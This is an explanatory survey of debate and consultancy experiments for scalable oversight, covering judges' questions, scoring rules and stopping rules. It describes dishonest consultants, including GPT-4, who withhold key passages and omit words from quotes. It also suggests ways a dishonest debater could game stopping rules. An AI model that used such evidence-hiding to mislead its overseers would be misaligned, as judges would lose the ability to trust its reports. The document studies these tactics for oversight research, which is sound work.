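In the consultancy, a person defended the wrong answer, opening with almost the same text as the dishonest debater. This judge asked questions for eleven rounds, but their credence in the correct answer stayed close to 0.5. In the third round the consultant quoted the scene with the Cubans, including the line about the invoice. The judge didn't see why the line mattered, because nobody was there to connect it with the stolen car.

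The judge came closest two rounds later, when asking what evidence someone defending the other answer would use. The consultant replied that the Cubans end up under arrest, quoted the beginning of the report, and called it a tough sell. The quotation ended two lines of dialogue before the Cubans' claim that a Russian had framed them, and the judge never asked for the lines that followed. The judge's credence in the correct answer fell to 0.3. The judge then asked for a plot summary, and then for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but neither contained anything useful. After several more rounds about whether the Pashkov in the scene was the real one, the judge gave up with a credence of 0.4, suspecting that the consultant was hiding evidence.

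The judge's questions helped little in the debate between two copies of GPT-4 on the same question. Both sides kept quoting the line about disturbances near the United States, one to show that Pashkov wanted a diversion and the other to show that he wanted disturbances. The judge asked them to respond to each other, to summarise the story and to use up their quotation allowance. After seven rounds the judge called the argument circular and ended the debate, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.65.

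### Seven missing words

A human consultant's omission came to light in a session about "Muck Man", a story in which doctors rebuild people's bodies for life on other planets. The question is what seems to be the main benefit of becoming a changeling, as the rebuilt people are called. The consultant had to defend superhuman powers, but the correct answer is efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

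The consultant's first statement quoted a few words saying that on other planets "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge asked what the passage was about, then asked for the text around it. The consultant supplied the beginning of the sentence, claimed that the whole paragraph was about people developing powers, and listed changelings who could glide, or jump like grasshoppers. The judge's credence in the correct answer had now fallen from 0.55 to 0.3, and two rounds later it was 0.25. For most of the session, then, the questions were helping the consultant, who was lying and had a plausible reply to each one.

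Then the judge stopped asking about changelings in general and asked the consultant for the text between two quotes. The consultant responded with a passage about a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by becoming changelings. A gap remained just before that passage, so the judge asked for the text between positions 844 and 866. The consultant quoted a phrase about planetary development companies and another about high pay attracting few people, but left out the seven words between them. It was clear from the position numbers that words were missing. The judge moved to 0.6 for the correct answer and demanded the complete text.

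The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", which implied that superhuman powers were not much of an attraction. The judge's credence in the correct answer rose to 0.9. Before ruling, the judge wrote out the opposing account in full and asked for a reply. In that account, the process adapts bodies to other planets, and the law offers it to prisoners because few free people want it. The consultant fell back on one character's personal motives, and the judge stayed at 0.9, adding that the consultant's dodginess about quotes had not helped.

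The consultancy took nine rounds, and Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical for consultancies. It depended on the judge reading position numbers closely enough to notice a seven-word gap, and on where the consultant had chosen to quote. The decisive sentence happened to come directly after the consultant's own evidence, so the judge could reach it by asking for more of the same passage. If the consultant had quoted only from the other end of the story, the judge would have had no reason to look there.

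### Where the questions fail

Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. If about half of the 96 consultancies had a dishonest consultant, as the design intended, the overall accuracy of 74% means that judges were right nearly 90% of the time when the consultant was honest.

The researchers also tagged every wrong verdict with one or more causes. In 52% of the errors in human consultancy, about 13 of 25, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in roughly two thirds of the sessions that a dishonest consultant won. These judges could ask anything, for as many rounds as they wanted, but they didn't know what to ask for. The OpenAI team described a similar problem with judges who do not suspect that a word has several meanings, though here the judges were unaware of a passage in the text.

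A judge who always suspects that a consultant is leaving out evidence can't use that suspicion to tell honest consultants from dishonest ones. At the end of the session about "The Cool War", the judge suspected that the consultant was holding something back, and was right. In a session about another story, the judge ended by remarking that key evidence might have been left out, but that consultant was honest.

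In debates, failures looked different. The most common cause, in 46% of errors, was an honest debater who did not use the available evidence well, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had made. A question could help with an underused passage if the judge happened to ask for the right thing. It is not much use against an argument that the judge has overlooked, because judges do not ask about what they haven't noticed. (In a quarter of the errors the judge had stopped after a single round.)

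Often the judge's question only repeated a point the opposing debater had already made. In one of the randomly chosen transcripts, a woman named Starre claims an asteroid, and the dishonest debater said her grandfather had bought it for her. The honest debater objected that there was no evidence of a purchase, and in the next comment the judge asked for some. The judge got none and ruled correctly with 99% confidence. This exchange fits the 2018 argument against judges' questions, according to which the opponent should raise such objections first.

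A judge's questions can also hurt the honest side. In a debate about whether an officer named Perat trusted Evelyn, the heroine of "Stalemate in Space", the honest debater lied about the plot, claiming that an unnamed woman, not Evelyn, had killed a character called Kane. The killing had little to do with Perat's trust, but the judge asked both sides who had killed Kane, and the rest of the debate focused on that. The judge's credence in the correct answer had reached 0.75 by then, but it fell to 0.33 and then to 0.01 as the honest debater failed to prove the false claim.

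An honest mistake can have the same effect. In a debate about a story called "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater had misread where a thief hid some emeralds. The opponent pointed this out, and the judge asked the honest debater to reconcile the lie. The debater admitted the error and explained why it didn't affect the answer. The judge ruled for the other side, saying the main reason was that the honest debater had twice been caught in a lie. The OpenAI team had told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies, so a contradiction would identify the liar. When debaters can misread stories or lie for a good cause, a contradiction may only show who was careless.

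### Why GPT-4 was easier to catch than to trust

When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right in 87% of the sessions where it defended the wrong answer and 74% of those where it defended the correct one. With human consultants, judges did better when the consultant defended the correct answer. The gap for GPT-4 amounts to only about five sessions out of 76, so it could be chance, but the transcripts suggest a possible reason for a real difference.

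Michael and colleagues tentatively suggest that questioning can expose a lying consultant but can't confirm that one is honest. If GPT-4 contradicts itself or, when asked, makes a good case for the other answer, the judge has a strong sign that its assigned answer is wrong. If it does neither, the consultant may be honest, or the judge may not have asked the right question yet. This explains lingering doubt about honest consultants, but doubt alone should still leave a judge leaning towards the consultant's answer. It doesn't explain why judges ended up favouring the other answer in about a quarter of the honest sessions.

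A likely reason that honest sessions looked dishonest is that GPT-4 gave little evidence. The feedback sessions taught judges to treat arguments with few quotes as a sign of lying. But as a consultant, GPT-4 quoted only 169 new characters per round, compared with 402 for people, and judges often complained that they could not get it to quote more. The lack of quotes was therefore partly a tendency of the model, whichever answer it was defending.

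A session on the story "Out of the Iron Womb!" shows the drawback. The question was why a murderer is trying to kill a man named Bo, and GPT-4 defended the correct answer, that the reader never finds out. The judge used one of the recommended techniques and asked for evidence against the alternative, that the murderer was a rival of Bo's company. GPT-4 replied that the text contained no sign of a rivalry. An honest consultant could do no more, because there is no passage to quote for something the story leaves out. The judge ruled against GPT-4 with 99% confidence, finding it suspicious that it gave evidence only when asked and that none of the evidence disproved the other answer.

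The high rate at which judges caught GPT-4 lying may not last either. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 lies badly partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest, and they note that they may not have worked hard enough on its instructions to bring out any skill it had. Their human consultants had no such training to overcome, and judges who could question them just as freely were wrong four times in ten.

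## Deciding when to stop

A judge who can always ask another question must also decide when further answers are no longer worth waiting for. In the New York University debates, the judge could continue for as many rounds as seemed useful, but lost a small fraction of a point for each extra one. The judge therefore had to guess whether the next round would teach them enough to justify the penalty. For a judge whose credences match how often they are right, this choice has a fairly exact solution.

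### The judge's score

Suppose the judge gives probability p to the correct answer at the end, having chosen to continue t times. Michael and colleagues gave that judge a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

The best possible score is 0, for a judge who is certain of the right answer before hearing anything. A judge who stops immediately with a credence of 50% scores −1. Before the penalty, a final credence of 90% in the correct answer scores −0.15, and one of 10% scores −3.32. A bar chart on the judge's screen showed the score that the current credences would give if each answer were correct. The score affected only the leaderboard, since the researchers paid judges by the hour.

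The judge doesn't know which answer is correct, so the best a judge can do is maximise the expected score. If the judge believes that answer A is correct with probability q, but reports p, the expected score is

q log₂(p) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p) − 0.05t

The slope of this expression with respect to p has the same sign as q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal, and negative when p is above q, so the judge does best by reporting exactly q. The penalty doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't change this. A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting earns the best expected score, as it does here. For example, a judge who believes 70% expects a score of −0.88 from reporting 70%, −1.10 from reporting 90% and −2.00 from reporting 99%. Many simpler scores are not proper. If the score were just p, a judge who believed 70% would do best by reporting 100%.

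Michael and colleagues add that the judge has no reason to misreport credences in earlier rounds either. This is less certain, because the score depends only on the final credence, and the debaters can see the earlier ones. A judge whose credence is 80% might report 50% to make the leading debater produce more evidence, with no penalty to the judge's score.

Each debater's score is log₂ of the judge's final credence in their answer, with no penalty for the length of the debate. With a penalty, a debater who expected to lose would have a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing badly.

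### When another round is worth buying

An honest judge who stops with credence q expects a score of q log₂(q) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), before subtracting the penalties for earlier rounds. This is the negative of the entropy of the judge's belief. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and is 1 at a credence of 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0 at certainty. If the judge is calibrated, meaning that answers given 90% credence are right 90% of the time, another round improves the expected score whenever the judge expects it to reduce the entropy by more than 0.05 bits.

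A calibrated judge can't expect the next round to raise the credence, though. Someone who expected to be at 92% after the next round should already be at 92%. The judge can expect the credence to move up or down, and the uncertainty to fall on average. Michael and colleagues justified the penalty of 0.05 by saying that a judge at 90% gains from continuing even if confidence rises by only two points. Going from 90% to 92% is worth 0.067 bits, but this leaves out the rounds that lower the judge's confidence.

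Suppose that each round favours the true side with probability 0.75, independently of the others. A round that favours A then triples the odds on A, and a round that favours B divides them by three. A judge who is 90% confident in A has odds of 9 to 1. The chance that the next round favours A is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%. If it does, the odds rise to 27 to 1, a credence of 96.4%. Otherwise they fall to 3 to 1, a credence of 75%. The expected credence is still 90%, but the expected entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.40 bits. The judge should continue, because the round yields an expected 0.07 bits of information.

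| Credence in the leading answer | Expected yield of the next round (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.07 |
| 93% | 0.05 |
| 96% | 0.03 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

At 96% confidence, the next round yields only 0.03 bits, so a judge who looks one round ahead should stop. Looking further ahead makes continuing slightly more attractive, because a bad round would bring the judge down to 89%, where more rounds are worthwhile. Starting from 50%, a judge who stops on reaching 96% needs 5.6 rounds on average and scores about −0.50. Waiting for 99% takes 7.8 rounds and scores about −0.49. Looking only one round ahead therefore makes the judge stop a little early, but it barely lowers the score.

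The penalty also limits how long a debate is worth continuing. A judge who starts at 50% can gain at most one bit, which is exactly the penalty for twenty rounds. Quoting an average story in full would take about 55 rounds, so waiting for the whole text is never worthwhile.

Deciding when to stop is harder in real debates because the judge has no figure like 0.75 to work with. How much the next round would help depends on what the debaters still have to say, which the judge can only guess.

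### What the rounds were worth

Judges gained 0.09 bits per round in debates between people, more than the 0.05 deducted from their score for each round, but 0.01 or less in the other three conditions. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people, −1.16 in consultancies with GPT-4, −1.20 in debates between copies of GPT-4 and −1.24 in consultancies with people. As Michael and colleagues point out, the average judge in the last three conditions would have scored higher by giving each answer 50% at the start and stopping.

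This seems odd, since the judges in those conditions were right 74% to 80% of the time. Part of the reason is the penalty, which came to about 0.2 for four rounds. The rest is overconfidence. Without the penalty, their scores were still only between about −0.95 and −1.04, but judges who are right that often could have earned between −0.72 and −0.83 by stating their true accuracy every time. They lost the difference by being very sure of some wrong answers. (In consultancies with people, even a judge who always said 74% would have ended up slightly below −1 after paying for four rounds.)

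Continuing did help in some sessions, though the averages don't show it. The judge who found the seven missing words in "Muck Man" needed nine rounds and finished at 90%, for a score of about −0.6. The judge of the consultancy about "The Cool War" continued for eleven rounds, finished at 40% and scored about −1.9. After five or six rounds, neither judge could have known whether the consultant would eventually reveal something useful.

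An average per round also doesn't show how much the last round helped, which a judge has to estimate when deciding whether to stop. If judges learn more from early rounds than from later ones, they could continue a debate too long even when the average gain per round is well above the price.

One piece of advice from the feedback sessions was to end with low confidence when the debaters are not providing much information. In a debate about a story called "Rx", neither answer was right. The judge began at 50%, asked for a second round in case there was more evidence, was still confused, and ended with 60% on the answer marked correct. The judge scored −0.74 before the penalty for rounds, a reasonable result for a question that more rounds would probably not have settled.

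### Stopping too early

The more common mistake in debates was stopping too soon. In 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates between people, the judge had ruled after a single round. In another 8%, the judge switched answers and ended the debate in the same turn, which Michael and colleagues call a last-minute swing. For consultancies the figures were 8% and 4%. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition, so the debate figures come to about six early rulings and two swings. The researchers tagged only the wrong verdicts, so the figures don't show how often an early ruling was right.

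A debate about "The Avenger" illustrates the problem. In the story, scientists create superhumans of pure logic to fight alien invaders, and one superhuman, Robert, kills his creator, Peter. The question is what the reader can conclude about the opening scene by the end. The correct answer is that Robert feels emotional about the killing despite being logical, and the wrong one is that cold logic has won him over completely.

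The honest debater quoted the first paragraph, where a tear runs down the narrator's cheek. The dishonest debater summarised the plot and quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic. The judge lowered the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 30% and ended the debate, objecting that the honest debater relied on early information. But the question was about the opening scene, so the beginning was the right place to look, and the honest debater could have said so in one sentence.

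Michael and colleagues describe this as a highly confident judgment, but the judge was only at 70%. At that confidence, a round like those in the example above would yield 0.16 bits, three times the penalty for holding it. The judge said they wouldn't normally decide in the first round, but that there was unlikely to be any follow-up. So the judge's mistake was mostly a bad guess about what the next round would contain.

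Overconfidence also leads judges to stop too early, because they undervalue further evidence. When judges of debates between people were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. With rounds like those in the example, a judge who is 99% confident expects the next round to yield about 0.01 bits and stops. If the judge's real chance of being right is 88%, the round would yield about 0.08 bits. A proper scoring rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe, but it can't make those beliefs accurate.

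The researchers also suspect that judges took into account the time and effort of judging another round, which the score left out. If so, the 0.05 penalty per round understated the burden of continuing, and a judge who stopped early may have been acting sensibly.

Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round after the first, and after any change in the judge's preferred answer. They also propose rewarding correct verdicts more strongly, so that the penalty for each round matters less in comparison. A stronger reward would help judges who stop because they are tired. It probably wouldn't have helped in "The Avenger", where the judge expected nothing from the next round, but a compulsory round would have given the honest debater a chance to reply. A compulsory round after a change of answer also lowers the judge's score only a little, because a judge who has just changed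 sides is usually still uncertain, and another round helps most then.

### Can a debater count on the last word?

Letting the judge decide when to stop also affects what the debaters say. In a debate of fixed length, a debater can put a false claim in the final statement, knowing that nobody will answer it. If the debate can always go on for another round, any false claim might be answered. Michael and colleagues think this makes the debaters' arguments more reliable throughout, and recommend training AI debaters in debates with no fixed length.

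Open length protects only partly against last-minute false claims. After the opening statements, Debater B always speaks second, so B's last statement goes unanswered whenever the judge stops. B doesn't know in advance which statement will be the last, but the judge's posted credences may give B a good idea. If the judge is at 90% for the other side, B can expect the debate to end soon and has little to lose from a bold false claim. The judge might believe the claim and stop immediately, which suggests that open length works best with a compulsory round after the judge changes their mind.

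The main evidence against short fixed debates comes from two earlier experiments by some of the same researchers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had freelance writers argue for the right or the wrong answer to QuALITY questions. Each writer had at most 500 characters and one to three short extracts, and did not see the opposing argument. Then 194 online workers each had 90 seconds to answer questions with access to the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts, and some saw the extracts and the arguments. The extracts made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

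One possible reason was that neither argument responded to the other, so the group added a second turn. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. The group also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. (Michael and colleagues describe both experiments as allowing 90 seconds.) The judges answered once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain if unsure.

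Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time on both occasions. Judges who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. When the researchers changed the incentives to favor abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell from about 21% to 13% among judges with arguments, but they also fell among judges without them. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

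A second turn didn't help, but it is hard to attribute this to length, because when Michael and colleagues got better results with longer debates, they had also hidden the story from the judge and let the judge ask questions. A fixed length doesn't by itself prevent accurate judging. In a later trial by Khan and colleagues, people accurately judged debates of exactly three rounds without access to the story.

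### How many rounds model judges can use

Khan and colleagues tested debate length directly, using language models as judges on 400 QuALITY questions. GPT-4-Turbo argued for up to six rounds. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive, a method called best-of-N.

Model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate as the debates grew longer, while weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. Extra rounds can't hurt an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore a useless argument, but a weak judge may lose track of a long exchange or believe a persuasive lie.

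Khan and colleagues suggest that the dishonest debater becomes more convincing as the debate goes on, partly because the honest one often chooses poor quotes. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated the candidate arguments in each round, its ratings of the dishonest debater's arguments fell from round to round, while its ratings of the honest debater's rose. Single arguments for the truth may improve while whole transcripts become harder to judge, but the experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

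In consultancy, model judges became more accurate with more rounds. Khan and colleagues think that judges start out too willing to agree with the consultant and become less so as the questioning continues. In their data, consultants became less persuasive over time whichever answer they defended. This is consistent with judges learning to distrust consultants in general, which helps when they start out believing almost everything. It would also explain why longer questioning helped the model judges but did little for the people in New York, who already knew that a consultant might be lying.

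Human and model judges also seem to need different numbers of rounds. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during the pilot experiments, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds so that debaters could criticise each other in the second and defend themselves in the third. This also left room for two comments by the judge, and fixing the number prevented judges from stopping too early.

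A later experiment suggests that a single criticism can be enough when the judge can check it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model attempted programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairs of models, and in those three, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

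The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. If the critic's first message contained an input on which a program fails, the judge could test it immediately, and a reply from the other side added little. But a judge who relies on debaters for evidence from a hidden story may need several requests to get a missing passage. Elasky and colleagues also note that they measured only the verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful for training. The argument for leaving a debate's length open is largely about how debaters learn to behave when they expect a reply, so removing rebuttals from debates between trained models doesn't test it.

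### Rules that stop a debate automatically

Model judges can also end exchanges themselves, and researchers have developed several rules for this in multi-agent debate, where a few copies of a model propose answers, criticise each other's and then settle on one, often by majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate as a method of oversight. In multi-agent debate, every model's task is to find the right answer and none has to defend a wrong one, so stopping rules are meant to improve answers or save computing, not to catch a dishonest side.

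Early systems ran for a fixed number of rounds, usually two to five. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He et al., 2023) instead used an adaptive break, which lets a judge model end the debate before the limit. Later work has looked for more principled stopping rules.

Some of these rules are based on agreement. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a model judge scores how closely the agents' positions match after each round, from 0 to 1. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test then adds up the evidence for one hypothesis over another and ends the debate once the total passes a threshold on either side. The thresholds depend on how often the user is willing to be wrong. A judge who stops when the odds reach 27 to 1 is applying the same kind of test, but those odds concern which answer is true, while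 the consensus score measures only whether the agents agree. The consensus method saves computing but does not by itself improve the answers.

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) makes this objection to a rule by Hu and colleagues (2025) that stops a debate once the agents' answers are stable. Models tend to go along with opinions others express, so they can converge on a mistake and become more confident in it. The proposed alternative runs a fixed number of rounds and converts the agents' stated probabilities into a set of plausible answers, which the system uses to decide whether to act or pass the question on.

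Other rules directly estimate whether the answer is right. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) compares the debate so far with the most similar earlier debates whose correct answers are known. It uses them to calculate a deliberately low estimate of the chance that the current answer is correct, and stops the debate the first time this estimate reaches a threshold. If the method's assumptions hold, the chance of acting on a wrong answer stays below a limit that the user sets in advance. The method subtracts allowances for errors in the estimate from this limit, and the threshold is 100% minus what remains. If the limit is 10% and the allowances come to 4%, for example, 6% remains, so the debate stops when the estimate reaches 94%.

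A developer can also train a model to decide when to stop. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a moderator that chooses after each round whether to continue, and gives the final answer when the debate ends. To find out which of these two jobs matters, the researchers tested versions that did only one, with small Llama models as debaters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AMC and MATH500), yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).

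| Who decides when to stop | Who gives the answer | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained moderator | Trained moderator | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| Trained moderator | Majority vote | 79.4 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Trained moderator | Separate model judge | 80.4 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 |
| Nobody (always three rounds) | Trained moderator | 81.8 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
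| Untrained moderator | Untrained moderator | 79.8 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 |

Compared with always running three rounds, letting the trained moderator choose when to stop raised accuracy by between 2 and 10 percentage points. But when the moderator only chose when to stop and a majority vote gave the answer, most of the scores were no better than those of the untrained moderator. The decision to stop seems to be useful mainly to whoever has to give the answer, which makes sense if the moderator continues until it has what it needs. (The AMC scores fit a test of only 83 problems, so the gaps there amount to a few problems each.)

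These rules don't transfer directly to debates that supervise a possibly dishonest system. Debaters assigned to opposing answers never agree, so a rule that waits for consensus would never end the debate. A rule could instead end the debate once the judge's credence settles. That might have worked in the two consultancies described above, since the credence stayed near 50% for most of the eleven rounds about "The Cool War" but kept moving until the end in "Muck Man". However, a dishonest debater who had brought the judge to 85% for the wrong answer could then end the debate by saying nothing new. Comparing a debate with earlier ones has a similar weakness, because a dishonest debater could learn to imitate debates that ended with the right answer.

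## Questions against passive reading: a trial with human judges

In a trial with paid human judges that began in December 2023, Khan and colleagues compared judges who could ask questions with judges who only read. The New York debates did not include this comparison.

### The debaters and the judges

Every debater and consultant was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that had read the story. Another copy, which had not read the story, picked the best of 16 versions of each argument (best-of-N). In each of the three rounds, the debaters wrote at the same time. A debater had at most 150 words per argument and a consultant 300, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument in either protocol.

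Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people at $35 an hour. For a week, the recruits practised on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer each time. They then judged 24 hard questions about stories without seeing the correct answers. The researchers dropped those who agreed least with the others or explained their verdicts badly, which left 21. They did not select judges by accuracy on the hard questions, because anyone who needs debate in practice won't have correct answers to check judges against.

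Judges stated a probability for each answer in steps of five points, up to 95%, and could not choose 50%. In training they also saw a score based on a proper scoring rule, but many judges thought that the best strategy was always to give the highest confidence. The researchers removed the score and had everyone complete a calibration exercise from the forecasting website Metaculus. (A proper scoring rule only encourages honesty in people who understand it.)

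Five weeks of smaller experiments followed, then a four-week main test in which the 21 judges gave 953 judgments on 47 questions. No judge saw two questions about the same story. After the first week of training, the judges never learned whether they had been right, unlike the New York judges.

### Four conditions

| Condition | Who questions the AI | Who gives the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static debate | Nobody | A person, after reading the transcript |
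| Interactive debate | The person judging | The same person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A person, after reading the transcript |
| Interactive consultancy | The person judging | The same person |

In the interactive conditions, the judge could write a message after the first round and another after the second.

In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in the human judge's place, and the judge read the finished exchange. Comparing the two kinds of consultancy therefore means comparing a person's own questions with a model's. Only the debates can be compared with and without questions.

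The researchers rotated the questions so that each one appeared in all four conditions, with different judges. They also generated a new transcript for every judge, so that one unusually good or bad transcript could not decide the result for a question.

### Accuracy

Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, counting static and interactive sessions together. Their accuracy in debates was identical whether or not they could ask questions. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy both when they only read (p = 0.001) and when they asked questions (p = 0.048).

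The larger p-value in the interactive setting suggests a smaller gap. If the 953 judgments split evenly, each condition had about 238, and a simple comparison of two percentages would give these p-values for gaps of roughly 11 and 7 points. That would put static consultancy near 77% and interactive consultancy near 81%. One would expect a difference in this direction if people question a consultant better than GPT-4-Turbo does, but four points between groups of this size could easily be chance, and Khan and colleagues report no significant difference between static and interactive protocols.

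Two of the smaller experiments also included interactive judges. In November 2023 the researchers collected 567 judgments on 32 questions in all four conditions. The debaters were an earlier GPT-4 model, and the researchers did not filter their arguments for persuasiveness. In December they collected 241 judgments on 16 questions, with stronger debaters and only in the interactive conditions. Debate beat consultancy in both, as in every batch that included the two protocols.

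Neither experiment adds much evidence about whether asking questions helps judges. The December experiment had no judges who only read, and November's had only about 140 judgments per condition, if they were split evenly. Accuracy in static debate ranged from 86% to 92% across all the GPT-4 batches, which used different questions and versions of the debaters. That much variation would make it hard to detect a benefit of a few points from asking questions.

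### How large a benefit the trial could have missed

Two groups of 238 judgments that are each right 88% of the time have a difference with a standard error of

√(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 238) ≈ 0.030

The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that, or 5.8 points, in each direction. Questions could therefore have raised or lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points, and this trial could still have produced identical results. Going from 88% to 94% would halve the number of wrong verdicts, a large benefit for any method of supervision.

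If questions really raised accuracy by 5 points, a trial of this size would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 535 judgments per condition, or about 1,600 if the benefit were 3 points.

It is also unclear whether questions could have helped much more than this. They should matter most when the judge is unsure, and readers of static debates were at least 75% confident in 65% of cases. They were right in 94% of those, which implies that they were right in about 77% of the rest. If questions had raised that 77% to 90%, overall accuracy would have risen by less than 5 points. The trial would probably have missed a gain of that size, even though the questions would have been very useful to unsure judges.

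These calculations treat the judgments as independent, which makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. All of the judgments came from 21 people and 47 questions, with about five judgments per question in each condition. A hard question lowers accuracy in every condition, so difficulty alone does not distort the comparison. But asking questions may help with only some stories, or may help only judges who are good at it. The result would then depend on which stories and judges were in the trial. If such differences created a correlation of 0.1 among the five or so judgments per question, the margin of error would grow from about 6 points to about 7.

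Khan and colleagues conclude that interaction with a non-expert doesn't help in debates where only the debaters have the text. Their data support only the weaker claim that two messages from the judge did not produce a large gain.

### What went wrong in the 161 wrong verdicts

The researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for each of the 161 wrong verdicts, and assigned each verdict one or more causes. About 105 of the wrong verdicts came from consultancies and 57 from debates. The table shows the main causes, as percentages of the wrong verdicts in each protocol.

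| Cause | Consultancies (%) | Debates (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74 | – |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 14 | – |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11 | 25 |
| Honest side chose poor quotes | 13 | 67 |
| Honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | – | 26 |
| Correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes | 5 | 26 |
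| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 4 | 14 |
| Exchange was hard to follow | 1 | 9 |
| Honest side did not address the judge's questions | 3 | 5 |

The table combines static and interactive sessions, so it can't show whether any kind of error became rarer when the judge could ask questions. But it does help us weigh the possible reasons why asking questions made no visible difference.

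**Debaters may have ignored the judge.** This seems plausible given the setup. Debaters had a set task in each round, such as criticising the opponent in the second, and had to fit both that and any answer to the judge into 150 words. The copy that chose between versions of each argument picked the one it rated most persuasive, which was not necessarily the one that best answered the judge. While testing their prompts, the researchers did notice debaters failing to engage with the judge. But unanswered questions contributed to only about three of the 57 wrong verdicts in debates. Even if all three came from interactive debates, that would be about one in ten of the errors there.

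**Two messages may be too few.** The New York judges had no such limit, but they stopped debates between people after fewer than three rounds on average, so they wrote between rounds about as often as the judges in this trial. The limit probably mattered more in consultancy, where the New York judges sometimes needed many more rounds. Two messages let a judge ask for a passage and follow up once, but the judge who found the seven missing words in "Muck Man" needed far more than that.

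**The debaters often chose poor quotes.** This contributed to about 38 of the 57 wrong verdicts. Often the honest debater didn't use a passage that clearly showed the correct answer or disproved something the dishonest debater had said. Some debaters repeated quotes from earlier rounds. A judge who has not read the story doesn't know that a better passage exists, and a judge who requests more evidence is asking the same debater who failed to find it.

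In the researchers' survey, 81% of the judges said they relied mostly on quotes to decide, so a question would change few verdicts unless it produced a better quote. The researchers conclude that the debaters, not the judges, limit accuracy, and another of their experiments supports this. When they replaced GPT-4-Turbo with the weaker models Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, human judges were less accurate than in any of the GPT-4 experiments.

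**The opponent may already have raised what mattered**, as the 2018 proposal would predict. The honest debater failed to answer the opponent properly in about 15 of the 57 wrong verdicts, or 3% of all debates. A judge could have fixed some of these by asking the honest debater to respond to a particular point. But even if questions had prevented all of these errors, accuracy would have risen by only about 3 points, which the trial was too small to detect. The data are therefore consistent with both this explanation and a small real benefit from questions.

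The judges may also have been poor questioners, since they practised interactive judging with feedback on only a few easy questions. Finally, the New York transcripts contain judges' questions that helped and others that hurt, and an average can hide these differences.

Of these explanations, poor quotes have the most evidence. The others could be tested with better debaters, who would leave out fewer passages that a judge might ask about. If questions still made no difference, the opponent would be the more likely reason.

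### Consultants who hide the evidence

About 78 of the 105 wrong verdicts in consultancies involved evidence that the judge could not get from a dishonest consultant. If about half the consultants were dishonest, as the design intended, such verdicts occurred in roughly a third of the sessions with a dishonest consultant. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have disproved it, even when the judge asked for them. The problem was more common here than in the New York consultancies with human consultants, where it contributed to about half of the wrong verdicts.

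Debate also made the result depend less on who was judging. Accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debates than in consultancies, and nearly all of the extra variation came from sessions with a dishonest consultant. With an honest consultant, judges differed about as little as they did in debates. This fits the New York finding that the outcome of a consultancy depends heavily on what the judge thinks to ask, though here a model had asked the questions in half of the sessions. (In the survey, 75% of the judges said they found debates easier to judge than consultancies.)

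### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

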